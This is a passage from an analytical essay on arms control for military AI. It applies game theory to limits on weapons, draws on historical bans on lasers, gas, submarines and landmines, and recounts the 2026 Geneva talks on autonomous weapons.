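Fearon observed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that without anarchy, states could commit to using weapons only in defence. Under anarchy they can't, so even rivals that expect to stay equal have to keep some forces. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use arms to deter attack, to conquer, and to get their way in other disputes. The two can cooperate by limiting their forces, but only as far as the risk of attack allows. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint".

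Arming to deter also makes peace less attractive. A government with 100 to spend has 90 left for everything else in peacetime if it puts 10 into weapons, but only 70 if it has to put in 30. A war that would remove the rival for good then looks better by comparison. The rival must hold more arms to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival as well. In Fearon's model, two governments would waste money this way even if they understood each other perfectly, whereas the usual account of the security dilemma attributes the waste to peaceful states being unsure of each other's aims.

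Very low limits also allow a small secret buildup to produce a large lead. In *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011), weapons accumulate from one period to the next, and equal states may build until a one-period "break out" no longer gives enough of an advantage. If two states hold 10 drone swarms each and one secretly builds 20 more in a year, it leads by three to one. If they hold 100 each, the same 20 give it a lead of only 1.2 to one. A total ban on a weapon that factories can produce quickly may therefore be less stable than a generous ceiling. A ban on software is even harder to keep stable, because a state that kept one copy could install it on every suitable machine it owned within days.

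### Would a lead in AI be decisive, and would it last?

Relative gains and commitment problems both become severe if the first state to build very advanced AI would gain a military advantage that no rival could undo. Katzke and Futerman accept that premise for the sake of argument. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, rejects it, at least between nuclear powers. To escape mutual vulnerability, a state would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand. A worried rival could add decoys or disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and it could get around even a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs in.

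If Fearon is right, a state that cheats has only a small chance of gaining a lead so large that its nuclear rival could never punish it. This helps sustain reciprocity, which breaks down when that chance is high. He is less confident about conventional war, where a state whose AI could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's command systems might gain a great deal, at least in the short run. He also bases his estimates on judgement rather than numbers, and a leader who disagreed might race anyway.

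How long a lead lasts depends on how fast the rival can copy the weapon. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads, and the SALT I agreements of 1972 did not restrict them. The Soviet Union had its own by the middle of the decade, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads, which worried Americans for years.

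AI will probably spread faster than either, because researchers publish and change employers, companies sell their models to the public, and a thief can steal a finished model by copying a file. But AI may speed up AI research itself, so that a small lead grows before the rival can copy the leader's work. The best chips are also much harder to copy than ideas.

A lead in AI models becomes a military lead only when armed forces can use the technology. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. If American models were eight months ahead and the Pentagon took 24 months to field a new capability, a Chinese military that took 18 months would be only two months behind. If it took 12, it would be first. It is hard to tell from public evidence which military is quicker. American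 forces have used AI targeting in a large war, while China runs many quick, cheap AI projects. This evidence does not give a single figure for the gap, and a negotiator should distrust any such estimate.

A shortage of people who can check AI's work may be another bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes tasks cheaper to carry out, the human capacity to verify the results becomes the scarce resource. They write about economies, but their argument also applies to a military headquarters that receives more targets than its officers can review. A leading state would then gain less from its better models than their abilities suggest, unless it stopped checking their output. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to find it profitable to deploy AI without verifying its work, and a military that feared losing its lead would face the same temptation.

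### Compensation and equal ratios

Negotiators can make an uneven deal acceptable by compensating the side that gains less. If a limit is worth 2 points to A and 4 to B, a transfer of 1 point from B to A gives each 3, and both accept at any *k* below 1. Grieco collected examples from dealings among friendly states. Italy and Ireland received subsidies to join the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. Rivals have to choose the compensation more carefully, since advanced chips or model access would add to the recipient's military strength. Trade concessions are also possible, but they tie the limit to other disputes.

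The alternative is to write the limit so that neither side's position changes, which is less simple than it sounds. Let A have 300 drone swarms and B 200:

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300 | 200 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Each cuts by half | 150 | 100 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Each scraps 100 | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 100 | None |

All three rules treat the states equally in some sense, so each state can defend the one it likes best. Fearon showed that governments bargain harder when they expect to live with the terms for a long time, and a fixed ratio encourages this hard bargaining.

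The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japanese naval officers still resented the lower figure, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, which was ahead in bombers and multiple warheads. Although these advantages offset each other, Congress disliked the arrangement and asked for equal levels in any later treaty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles avoided this dispute by setting the limit at zero for both superpowers, although the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

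These treaties counted ships and missiles, whose quality changed slowly enough for a ratio to remain a useful measure of relative strength for several years. Two fleets of 100 drones are not equal if one has much better software, and an update could reverse the advantage overnight. A ratio for military AI would therefore need frequent review, and each review would give the side that had pulled ahead a chance to demand a more favorable ratio.

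## Choosing which military uses of AI to limit

A software update can upset the balance between two drone fleets whatever their relative sizes, so negotiators may do better to limit something other than numbers. They can restrict a weapon at any stage from research to use in war, and the stage they choose affects how tempting it is to cheat and how easily the two sides can agree that someone has cheated.

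### What an agreement can limit

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) sort past agreements by the stage at which they apply. The table adds visible capabilities and tests to their list.

| Object of the limit | Past example | Temptation to cheat | Clarity of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | No weapons treaty from 1868 to 1936 tried to stop the underlying science | High: the work is easy to hide and could bring a lasting lead | Poor: civilian laboratories do the same work |
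| Capability, such as range or payload | 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Moderate: new hardware takes time to build | Good if outsiders can see the feature |
| Possession | 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | High if a small hidden stock gives a large lead | Good for objects, poor for software |
| Deployment | 1971 ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed | Low if the rival can deploy as quickly | Good within a defined place |
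| A particular use | 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas | Low in peacetime, high in a war that is going badly | Good for a simple rule, poor for one with exceptions |
| Tests | 1963 ban on nuclear tests except underground | Moderate: a state cannot fully trust a weapon it has not tested | Good for explosions, poor for simulations |

A ban on use lets both sides keep the weapon. This makes misplaced trust less harmful, because a deceived state can reply in kind at once. If the prospect of a quick reply lowers the standard payoff for cheating, T, from 5 to 4 and raises the payoff for being cheated, S, from 0 to 0.5, the discount factor at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. The drawback is that the weapons are ready when a war starts and leaders stop caring much about future rounds. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that restraint in the world wars might have been easier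 if armed forces had not owned the prohibited weapons at the outset.

States can get around the difficulty of inspecting software by limiting weapons' physical capabilities. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states worried about swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all armed small drones, regardless of how intelligent they are. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not only those with nuclear warheads. But under such broad limits, each side also gives up weapons that worried nobody. If this lowers the reward for joint restraint, R, from 3 to 2.6, the discount factor needed to deter cheating rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

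An agreement on tests can forbid or require them. In 2022 the United States promised to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. Such tests scatter debris that other countries can track, so a breach would be obvious. For AI, a promise to test more may be more useful than a ban, since states in a hurry may field systems before they are ready. A government has some reason of its own to keep that promise, because unreliable weapons endanger its troops.

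### Lasers, gas and submarines

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success or failure of past limits to how much states wanted them and how workable they were. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value, and Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence. A limit is workable when the line is clear, states can obey it and check that others do, and few states have to agree. Timing also matters, because before a weapon is deployed, no army depends on it and no office defends its budget, but nobody knows its military value either.

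Blinding lasers met most of these conditions. Doswald-Beck (1996) writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction when Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. By 1995 a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could injure soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted one that could blind people a kilometre away. The United States was the only country to oppose a ban outright at a preparatory meeting that January. It changed its position in September, after a report by Human Rights Watch and a letter from 51 members of Congress.

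The protocol that states adopted in October 1995 forbids the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their functions. It allows lasers that measure distances, guide weapons or disable optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. Negotiators left out production, partly because a ban on it would have required intrusive inspections. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the same month the protocol was adopted. Crootof (2015) reported in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state had used such a weapon in armed conflict.

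Chemical weapons have a more mixed history. In 1899 European states banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany argued that the ban did not cover canisters. Germany acted partly because it feared that France would get an effective gas weapon first, and mistaken newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear. Both sides then used gas heavily, but it accounted for less than 1% of the war's deaths. In the Second World War the major powers held large stocks of chemical weapons but hardly used them against each other. By then they knew that gas would bring retaliation without deciding the war.

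The rules on submarines failed twice. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see to the crew's safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. Germany mostly followed the rules when the war began in 1914. But Britain had armed merchant ships and told them to fire on or ram submarines, and by 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. Governments reaffirmed the same rules in 1930 and 1936. Hitler ordered his navy to obey them on the day Britain declared war, but relaxed the order within weeks. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

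The submarine rules were reasonably clear but failed because obeying them could get a submarine sunk. In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, a captain who obeyed them when facing an armed merchant ship received S, the payoff for cooperating while the other side defects. A rule that a person must approve every drone attack could fail in the same way if jamming cuts the link between the drone and its operator. A side that obeyed the rule would be unable to attack with its drones just when it needed them.

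The 1899 gas ban described a delivery method, so Germany could evade it by using another. The laser protocol instead describes what the weapon is for. Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining new weapons by the intent behind them, because negotiators rarely predict technical details correctly. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* also favours restricting behaviour and how forces use weapons. But the submarine rules restricted behaviour too and failed, so this approach works only if soldiers can follow the rule under fire.

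### How much these cases can prove

A collection of attempted limits leaves out most of the weapons that nobody tried to limit, so it cannot show how often restraint is possible. It also makes military value hard to judge fairly, because once states have given up a weapon, historians may conclude that it was never worth much. The claim that states give up only weak weapons then becomes true by definition. Evidence from before the agreement is more reliable. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that blinding lasers had limited military utility, but the American and Chinese models of these lasers suggest that some buyers and sellers thought otherwise in early 1995.

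There are also too few cases to test the many explanations for why bans succeed. Crootof draws on her own research and that of Sean Watts, another legal scholar, to list twelve traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers had so many of these traits that the success of the ban on them cannot show which ones mattered.

The cases show that states can ban a weapon before anybody has used it in battle, and that enemies can leave a weapon in storage throughout a total war. Ypres shows that a legal ban is not enough by itself. We can't infer from these cases how likely a ban on some use of AI would be to hold.

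### What arms control is for

Governments can want the same limit for different reasons. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, traces three purposes to three beliefs about what causes war:

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What the agreement should do | A common objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms makers and others who profit from militarism | Reduce weapons and weaken those interests | It may remove the forces that deter attack |
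| Stability | Weapons that reward striking first | Restrict those weapons and allow defensive ones | Many weapons serve both attack and defence |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep peaceful states ahead | Each state thinks it is the peaceful one |

Maurer argues that successful agreements, such as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, have often served several purposes at once. Supporters can also expect to benefit at different times. A disarmament campaigner might welcome a narrow ban as a first step, while a general might support it because it ends a rival's programme now.

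The three purposes lead to different limits on military AI. A state seeking stability would keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, while one seeking disarmament would support a broad ban on autonomous weapons. A state seeking advantage would want to restrict whatever its rival does better, so a country with the biggest drone factories might propose limits on software. An official should therefore ask who would be ahead after a proposed limit, even if the proposal is about safety.

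Sceptics think hostile states pursue only advantage and accept limits only on what they do not need. The strategist Colin Gray argued in 1992 that arms control must fail when political relations are hostile, and Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, supports that view with a century of examples. She argues that the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and delayed modernising them after the Cold War, and that none of its adversaries responded with similar restraint. The laser ban offers the sceptics some support. Inter Press Service quoted an activist who said that American negotiators' "idea is to have their present programmes sanctioned". But the United States cancelled the rifle-mounted laser, which counts against that reading, although it kept its other lasers.

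However, a state may not "need" a weapon either because it would gain little even from being the only one to use it, or because it would gain little once its enemy used it too. In the second case T is high but P is low, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Gas seems to have been such a weapon by 1939. It was useful against unprotected troops and forced any enemy to fight in masks, but both sides would have suffered if both had used it. The sceptics are right that states seldom give up a weapon that remains decisive when everybody has it, but their argument is weaker against limits on weapons that lose most of their value once the enemy uses them too.

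### Restraint because a weapon seems illegitimate

Payoffs may not fully explain why states refrain from using a weapon. Some theorists argue that states also refrain because they come to think the weapon is wrong, or that civilised countries do not use it. A norm of this kind becomes a taboo when officials stop considering the weapon at all. If payoffs explain restraint, states should use a banned weapon whenever it helps against an enemy that cannot retaliate, but if a norm explains it, they should still refrain.

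The record on gas mostly supports the payoff explanation. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Syria's government used it against its own people. Many states joined the 1925 protocol on condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy used gas first. The political scientist James Morrow, whose work Lamberth and Scharre describe, studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare." He also found that democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a treaty their enemy had broken.

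Other cases are hard to explain without norms. Police forces and hunters use bullets that expand inside the body, yet armies have mostly avoided them since the 1899 ban. The United States, which never joined that ban, generally avoids them too. The laser protocol forbids using a laser to blind a soldier, even though it is legal to kill him with one. Payoffs alone are unlikely to produce these distinctions, although armies give up little by following either rule.

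Norms can also weaken. In 1938 the League of Nations unanimously condemned the bombing of civilians, and within a few years bombers were destroying whole cities. More than 160 states joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A norm seems to hold best when states give up little by obeying it. A norm against some use of AI would therefore be easier to establish before armies depend on that use. Wide use in war could also make it seem normal, as happened with bombing.

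### Four candidates

**AI in nuclear launch decisions.** A rule that only a person may decide to launch is short and has an obvious focal point. Both sides have reason to want it, because a machine's mistake could kill people on either side. A state whose forces can survive an attack gives up little military advantage by accepting the rule, because it doesn't need to launch within minutes. A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has more reason to automate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that danger, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. The rule's weakness is that it still lets software produce the warning of an attack. A president who has six minutes to act on that warning is formally in control but may have little basis for disagreeing with it. Lamberth and Scharre also point out that a rival probably could not observe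 a breach.

**Weapons that attack people without human approval.** Crootof judged in 2015 that only one of her twelve traits, the support of campaign groups, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Such weapons can react faster than people, some were already in use, and they had no agreed definition. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* had presented the ban on blinding lasers as a model and argued that the power of autonomous weapons made an early ban more urgent. That gives campaigners a reason to act but does not make the weapons less attractive to armies.

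A narrower ban, covering only autonomous attacks on people, would do better by Crootof's own criteria. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against missiles and vehicles, and could still use them against soldiers if a person approved the attack. The ban on anti-personnel mines would be a precedent, since these mines are simple machines that attack people without anybody's approval. The distinction between attacking people and attacking vehicles would still be hard to maintain where soldiers travel in vehicles, or where an update can turn an anti-tank drone into an anti-personnel one.

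Many states support a ban on autonomous weapons, but some of the states that matter most do not. In November 2026, halfway through a UN conference in Geneva, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference still ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

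**Offensive cyber agents** are AI programs that break into networks with little human direction. Entering another country's network without permission is a fairly clear-cut act, but the victim may be unable to tell whether an agent or a person did it. A state can also claim that it keeps its agents for testing its own defences. Most attacks cause no visible injuries, so public horror is unlikely to build support for a limit. Negotiators might get further by making certain targets off limits, such as the networks that control nuclear weapons, where an intrusion could frighten either side into launching. Those targets are harder to separate from others if the same networks also serve conventional forces, as the Pentagon's plan to connect its command systems implies.

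Armed forces already use decision-support software in war. Its uses range from predicting engine failures to proposing people to kill, with no natural line between those to limit and those to allow. If a rule required an officer to review every target, an officer could comply by approving one every 20 seconds. A minimum review time would be more precise, but it would slow down the side that obeyed it, and the submarine rules failed for the same reason.

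The ranking below treats each candidate as a whole. Clarity refers to how clearly a rule is worded, not to whether a rival could detect a breach. The ranking by cost is least certain for the middle two, since heavy jamming could greatly raise the cost of human approval for each attack.

| Use of AI | Military cost of a limit (1 = lowest) | Clarity of line (1 = clearest) | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
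| Nuclear launch decisions | 1 | 1 | Secure forces gain little from automation; "a person decides" is simple, but does not cover the advice that person receives |
| Attacks on people without human approval | 2 | 2 | Armies keep other autonomous weapons, but jamming can cut off the human; mixed targets and updates blur the line |
| Offensive cyber agents | 3 | 3 | Speed and surprise are valuable; intrusion is definable, but the part AI played in it is not |
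| Decision support | 4 | 4 | Forces already depend on it in war; ordinary office software shades into target selection |

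## Choosing which states to include

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so a rule about AI in nuclear launch decisions needs at most nine governments to agree. Dozens of states can build or buy drones that could attack people without human approval. A limit on such drones must either include many more governments or leave some out, and both choices have drawbacks.

### Why numbers make cooperation harder

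Each additional state makes an agreement harder to reach. Two states have one relationship to manage, 20 have 190, and 128 have 8,128. Oye compared the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments could settle between themselves, with the crisis of 1914, when it was far harder even to tell which states mattered and what each wanted. The effort of bargaining also reduces what states gain by cooperating.

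A larger group is more likely to include an unreliable member, such as a government that cares little about the future, can't control its own forces or misreads what others do. If each state independently has a 95% chance of being reliable, the chance that all of them are reliable is about 90% for two states and 36% for twenty.

Punishment is also harder to target when more states take part. Between two rivals, retaliation hurts only the state that cheated. In a group of 20, a state that starts arming again because one other has cheated also threatens the 18 that kept their word, and they may arm in response. Oye noted that in 1914, retaliating against one member of an alliance amounted to retaliating against all its members.

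### An example with 20 states

Suppose each of 20 states decides whether to give up a weapon. Giving it up lowers a state's own payoff by 4 and raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. A state that gives up the weapon alone gets 1 − 4 = −3, so no state gives it up.

| States holding back | Each of them gets | Each other state gets | One that leaves gets, if the rest stay |
|---|---|---|---|
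| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | (none left) | 19 |

Five is the smallest group whose members all gain. It is also fairly stable, because if one member leaves, the other four gain nothing by continuing, and if they give up, the state that left gets 0 instead of 1. In a group of six, a member that leaves gets 5 instead of 2 as long as the other five stay, and they have reason to stay because each still gains 1. Members of any larger group are similarly tempted to leave. In a single round, then, a group that forms at all tends to settle at five, and the other 15 states get 5 each without joining.

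Repetition helps in theory. If all 20 states threaten to arm forever after any breach, a state that cheats gets 19 once and nothing afterwards, so δ only has to be at least 3/19, or about 0.16. But the threat is hard to believe, because after one state cheats, the other 19 can still get 15 each by continuing to cooperate, and would get nothing if they carried out the threat. Mistakes also happen more often in a larger group. If each state breaks the rule by accident in 1% of rounds, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average with two states, and after only five or six with 20.

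The example treats every state as equally important, which is wrong for most weapons. Suppose instead that each of three major powers loses 4 by holding back and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2, while each of the other 17 states loses 0.5 and gives every state a benefit of 0.1. If only the three powers hold back, each gets 6 − 4 = 2, and the other states get 6 each. If only the 17 hold back, each of them gets 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. The 17 therefore gain from a treaty of their own, but much less than they would from an agreement among the three.

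### Institutions and smaller groups

Oye suggested two remedies. One is to build institutions, since shared rules make bargaining easier and joint enforcement lets states punish only the state that cheated. His example was CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the members of NATO kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union. Its members agreed on a list of prohibited exports, so none had to retaliate when another sold something that wasn't on it.

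In the 20-state example, a state that leaves a group of any size saves 3 if the others stay, because it avoids the cost of 4 and loses the 1 that its own restraint gave it. An institution could therefore hold all 20 together by giving members something worth more than 3 and denying it to everyone else. It might offer accident reports, testing methods or defences against drones. But as Oye pointed out, states must already cooperate a good deal to create and run an institution. Rivals would also hesitate to share anything of military use.

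The other remedy is to negotiate with fewer states. This usually reduces the total gain, and it can harm outsiders, who may then try to wreck the arrangement. When countries formed closed trading blocs in the 1930s, Britain sought preferential access to its empire's markets and tried to undermine other countries' deals. Some problems can't be solved by a smaller group, such as enforcing an embargo when a single supplier outside it can give the target the technology it wants.

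Like an embargo, a drone limit agreed only by the United States and China would leave many other sources, because Turkey, Iran, Israel and Ukraine also make armed drones. A limit on AI in nuclear launch decisions suits a small group much better, because only nuclear-armed states have such decisions to automate.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running attempt to include nearly every state is the talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 parties and works through protocols that each cover one kind of weapon. One protocol bans blinding lasers, for example. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but all the parties have to agree to adopt it.

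The convention has produced little since the 1990s. The Guardian reported that it had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). That figure leaves out a 2003 protocol on explosives left behind after a war.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UN, 2025). The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 states did. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), but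 only after American and Russian objections had weakened it.

The Review Conference of 16 to 20 November then had to decide how to proceed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) described this as a one-year extension of the group's deadline in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

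Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes how the conference opened with a dispute over the rights of observers. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026), Russia was expected to object to letting observer organisations speak, chiefly the European Union. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal during the week, but by Thursday evening other delegations had put all its main terms in square brackets, which mark disputed text.

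Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the successive drafts of the last night:

| Time | Proposed task for 2027 and 2028 | What supporters of a treaty had given up |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol | Nothing, except the one-year deadline some wanted |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law | A clear promise of new rules |
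| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", presumed to be a protocol | The certainty of a protocol |
| Later that night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
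| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 draft. Its chief delegate reportedly also said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. That may have been true, or the delegate may have been using the tactic Putnam described, in which a negotiator uses limits at home to win concessions abroad.

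The experts now have two years to write a text. Jurist reports that the parties will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a release that Ziegler reproduces. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions fit the wording. The old mandate was to write elements of an instrument and the new one is to write the instrument itself, but it does not have to be binding.

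The verb in a negotiating mandate probably matters less than the noun that names the goal. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. The Geneva experts, by contrast, have to produce only "an instrument".

### What the governments wanted

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026) relays the Guardian's account that Washington would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war. American diplomats have argued for years that those laws already apply to autonomous weapons, and that more precise weapons can spare civilians. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't require a person to approve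 each attack.

Russia also holds that existing law is enough. Jurist cites a working paper in which Russia argued that the experts must work by consensus and balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is using large numbers of drones in Ukraine, so a limit would immediately hurt its war effort.

China's stated position lies between the two camps. Since 2018 it has said that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them, and that states could negotiate a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. But it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. A 2022 Chinese paper called "unacceptable" only those lethal systems that operate without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed their makers' expectations. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so a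 ban on it would be close to harmony and would not restrict China's drone programmes.

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions and that machines choosing targets raise new problems. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Ireland, Italy, Brazil, Mexico, France and Germany were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not join them. France and Germany have large arms industries, so some supporters had something to give up.

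### Forums where no state has a veto

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but it isn't binding. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the parties to the Geneva convention to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States had supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, although that one asked for little more than a report.

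At the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each government decides whether to endorse a non-binding text. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed the next, in Seoul in 2024, including the United States but not China. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

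The United States also launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Governments that endorse it say they will review the legality of new systems, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Careful armed forces would do most of this anyway. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before inviting other states to endorse it.

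### Numbers, a veto or Deadlock?

The Geneva result seems to have depended more on which states objected than on how many took part. Supporters agreed on the main goal and differed mostly over whether to allow one year or two, while the United States and Russia resisted most strongly. A large number of states can still make unanimity harder. If each of 128 states decided independently and had a 99% chance of accepting a text, all of them would accept it only 28% of the time. The number of states would matter more later, when the parties to a treaty had to detect and punish cheating.

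The consensus rule explains more. Two-thirds of 128 is 86, so the 98 supporters that Stop Killer Robots counted could probably have started negotiations under a two-thirds rule. But the parties banned blinding lasers under the same consensus rule in 1995, even though the United States had opposed a ban that January, so the rule alone can't explain why one effort succeeded and the other failed. The difference seems to lie in what the major powers thought they would lose. The United States and China stayed out at A Coruña even though no state had a veto there.

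The evidence therefore points to the preferences of the major powers, but it doesn't establish Deadlock. The seven-state proposal contained no specific prohibitions, so Washington and Moscow were refusing to start negotiations, not rejecting a particular limit. Nobody asked them whether they would give up a weapon if their rivals verifiably did the same. The concessions of the last night don't settle whether Russia was in Deadlock or bargaining hard, either. Each time it refused a draft it got a weaker one, so it had good reason to keep refusing even if it would have accepted a stronger one. A better test would be to offer the major powers a narrow limit that took effect only if all of them accepted it.

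Both governments could have avoided being bound by staying out of the protocol, so neither had to block the talks. They may have feared that a treaty would make their weapons look illegitimate, discourage allies from using them, or cut off suppliers. If so, both governments think a treaty could affect them even if they never join.

### A treaty without the major military powers

Supporters of a ban on landmines faced the same consensus rule in 1996. That May, the parties to the convention tightened the rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. In October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty and sign it by the end of 1997. They finished the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

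States can also get around a veto by taking a treaty to the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Russia never joined the treaty, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

The landmine treaty had some influence on states outside it. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991 and stopped exporting them, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid large numbers of them there. The treaty evidently restrained a state with little need for mines more than one fighting a large land war.

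This model is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A country that clears its own minefields makes its farmers safer whatever its neighbours do, so many states could gain from the landmine treaty without restraint by their rivals. A state that gives up autonomous weapons gets no such benefit at home, and its security depends on what its rivals deploy. In the version of the 20-state example with three major powers, an autonomous weapons treaty on this model would be the one among the other 17 states. It would be more useful if its members included important suppliers of sensors, engines or chips and refused to sell them for banned weapons, but one willing supplier outside the treaty could sell them instead.

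The coalition might also shrink if negotiations moved outside the convention. France and Germany called for negotiations that would have included the United States, and they might not accept a ban that complicated fighting alongside American forces. No NATO member joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But if supporters wait until the experts finish in 2028, armies will have two more years to build their plans around the weapons, and the United States and Russia will still be able to block a protocol.

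## Proving compliance without exposing military secrets

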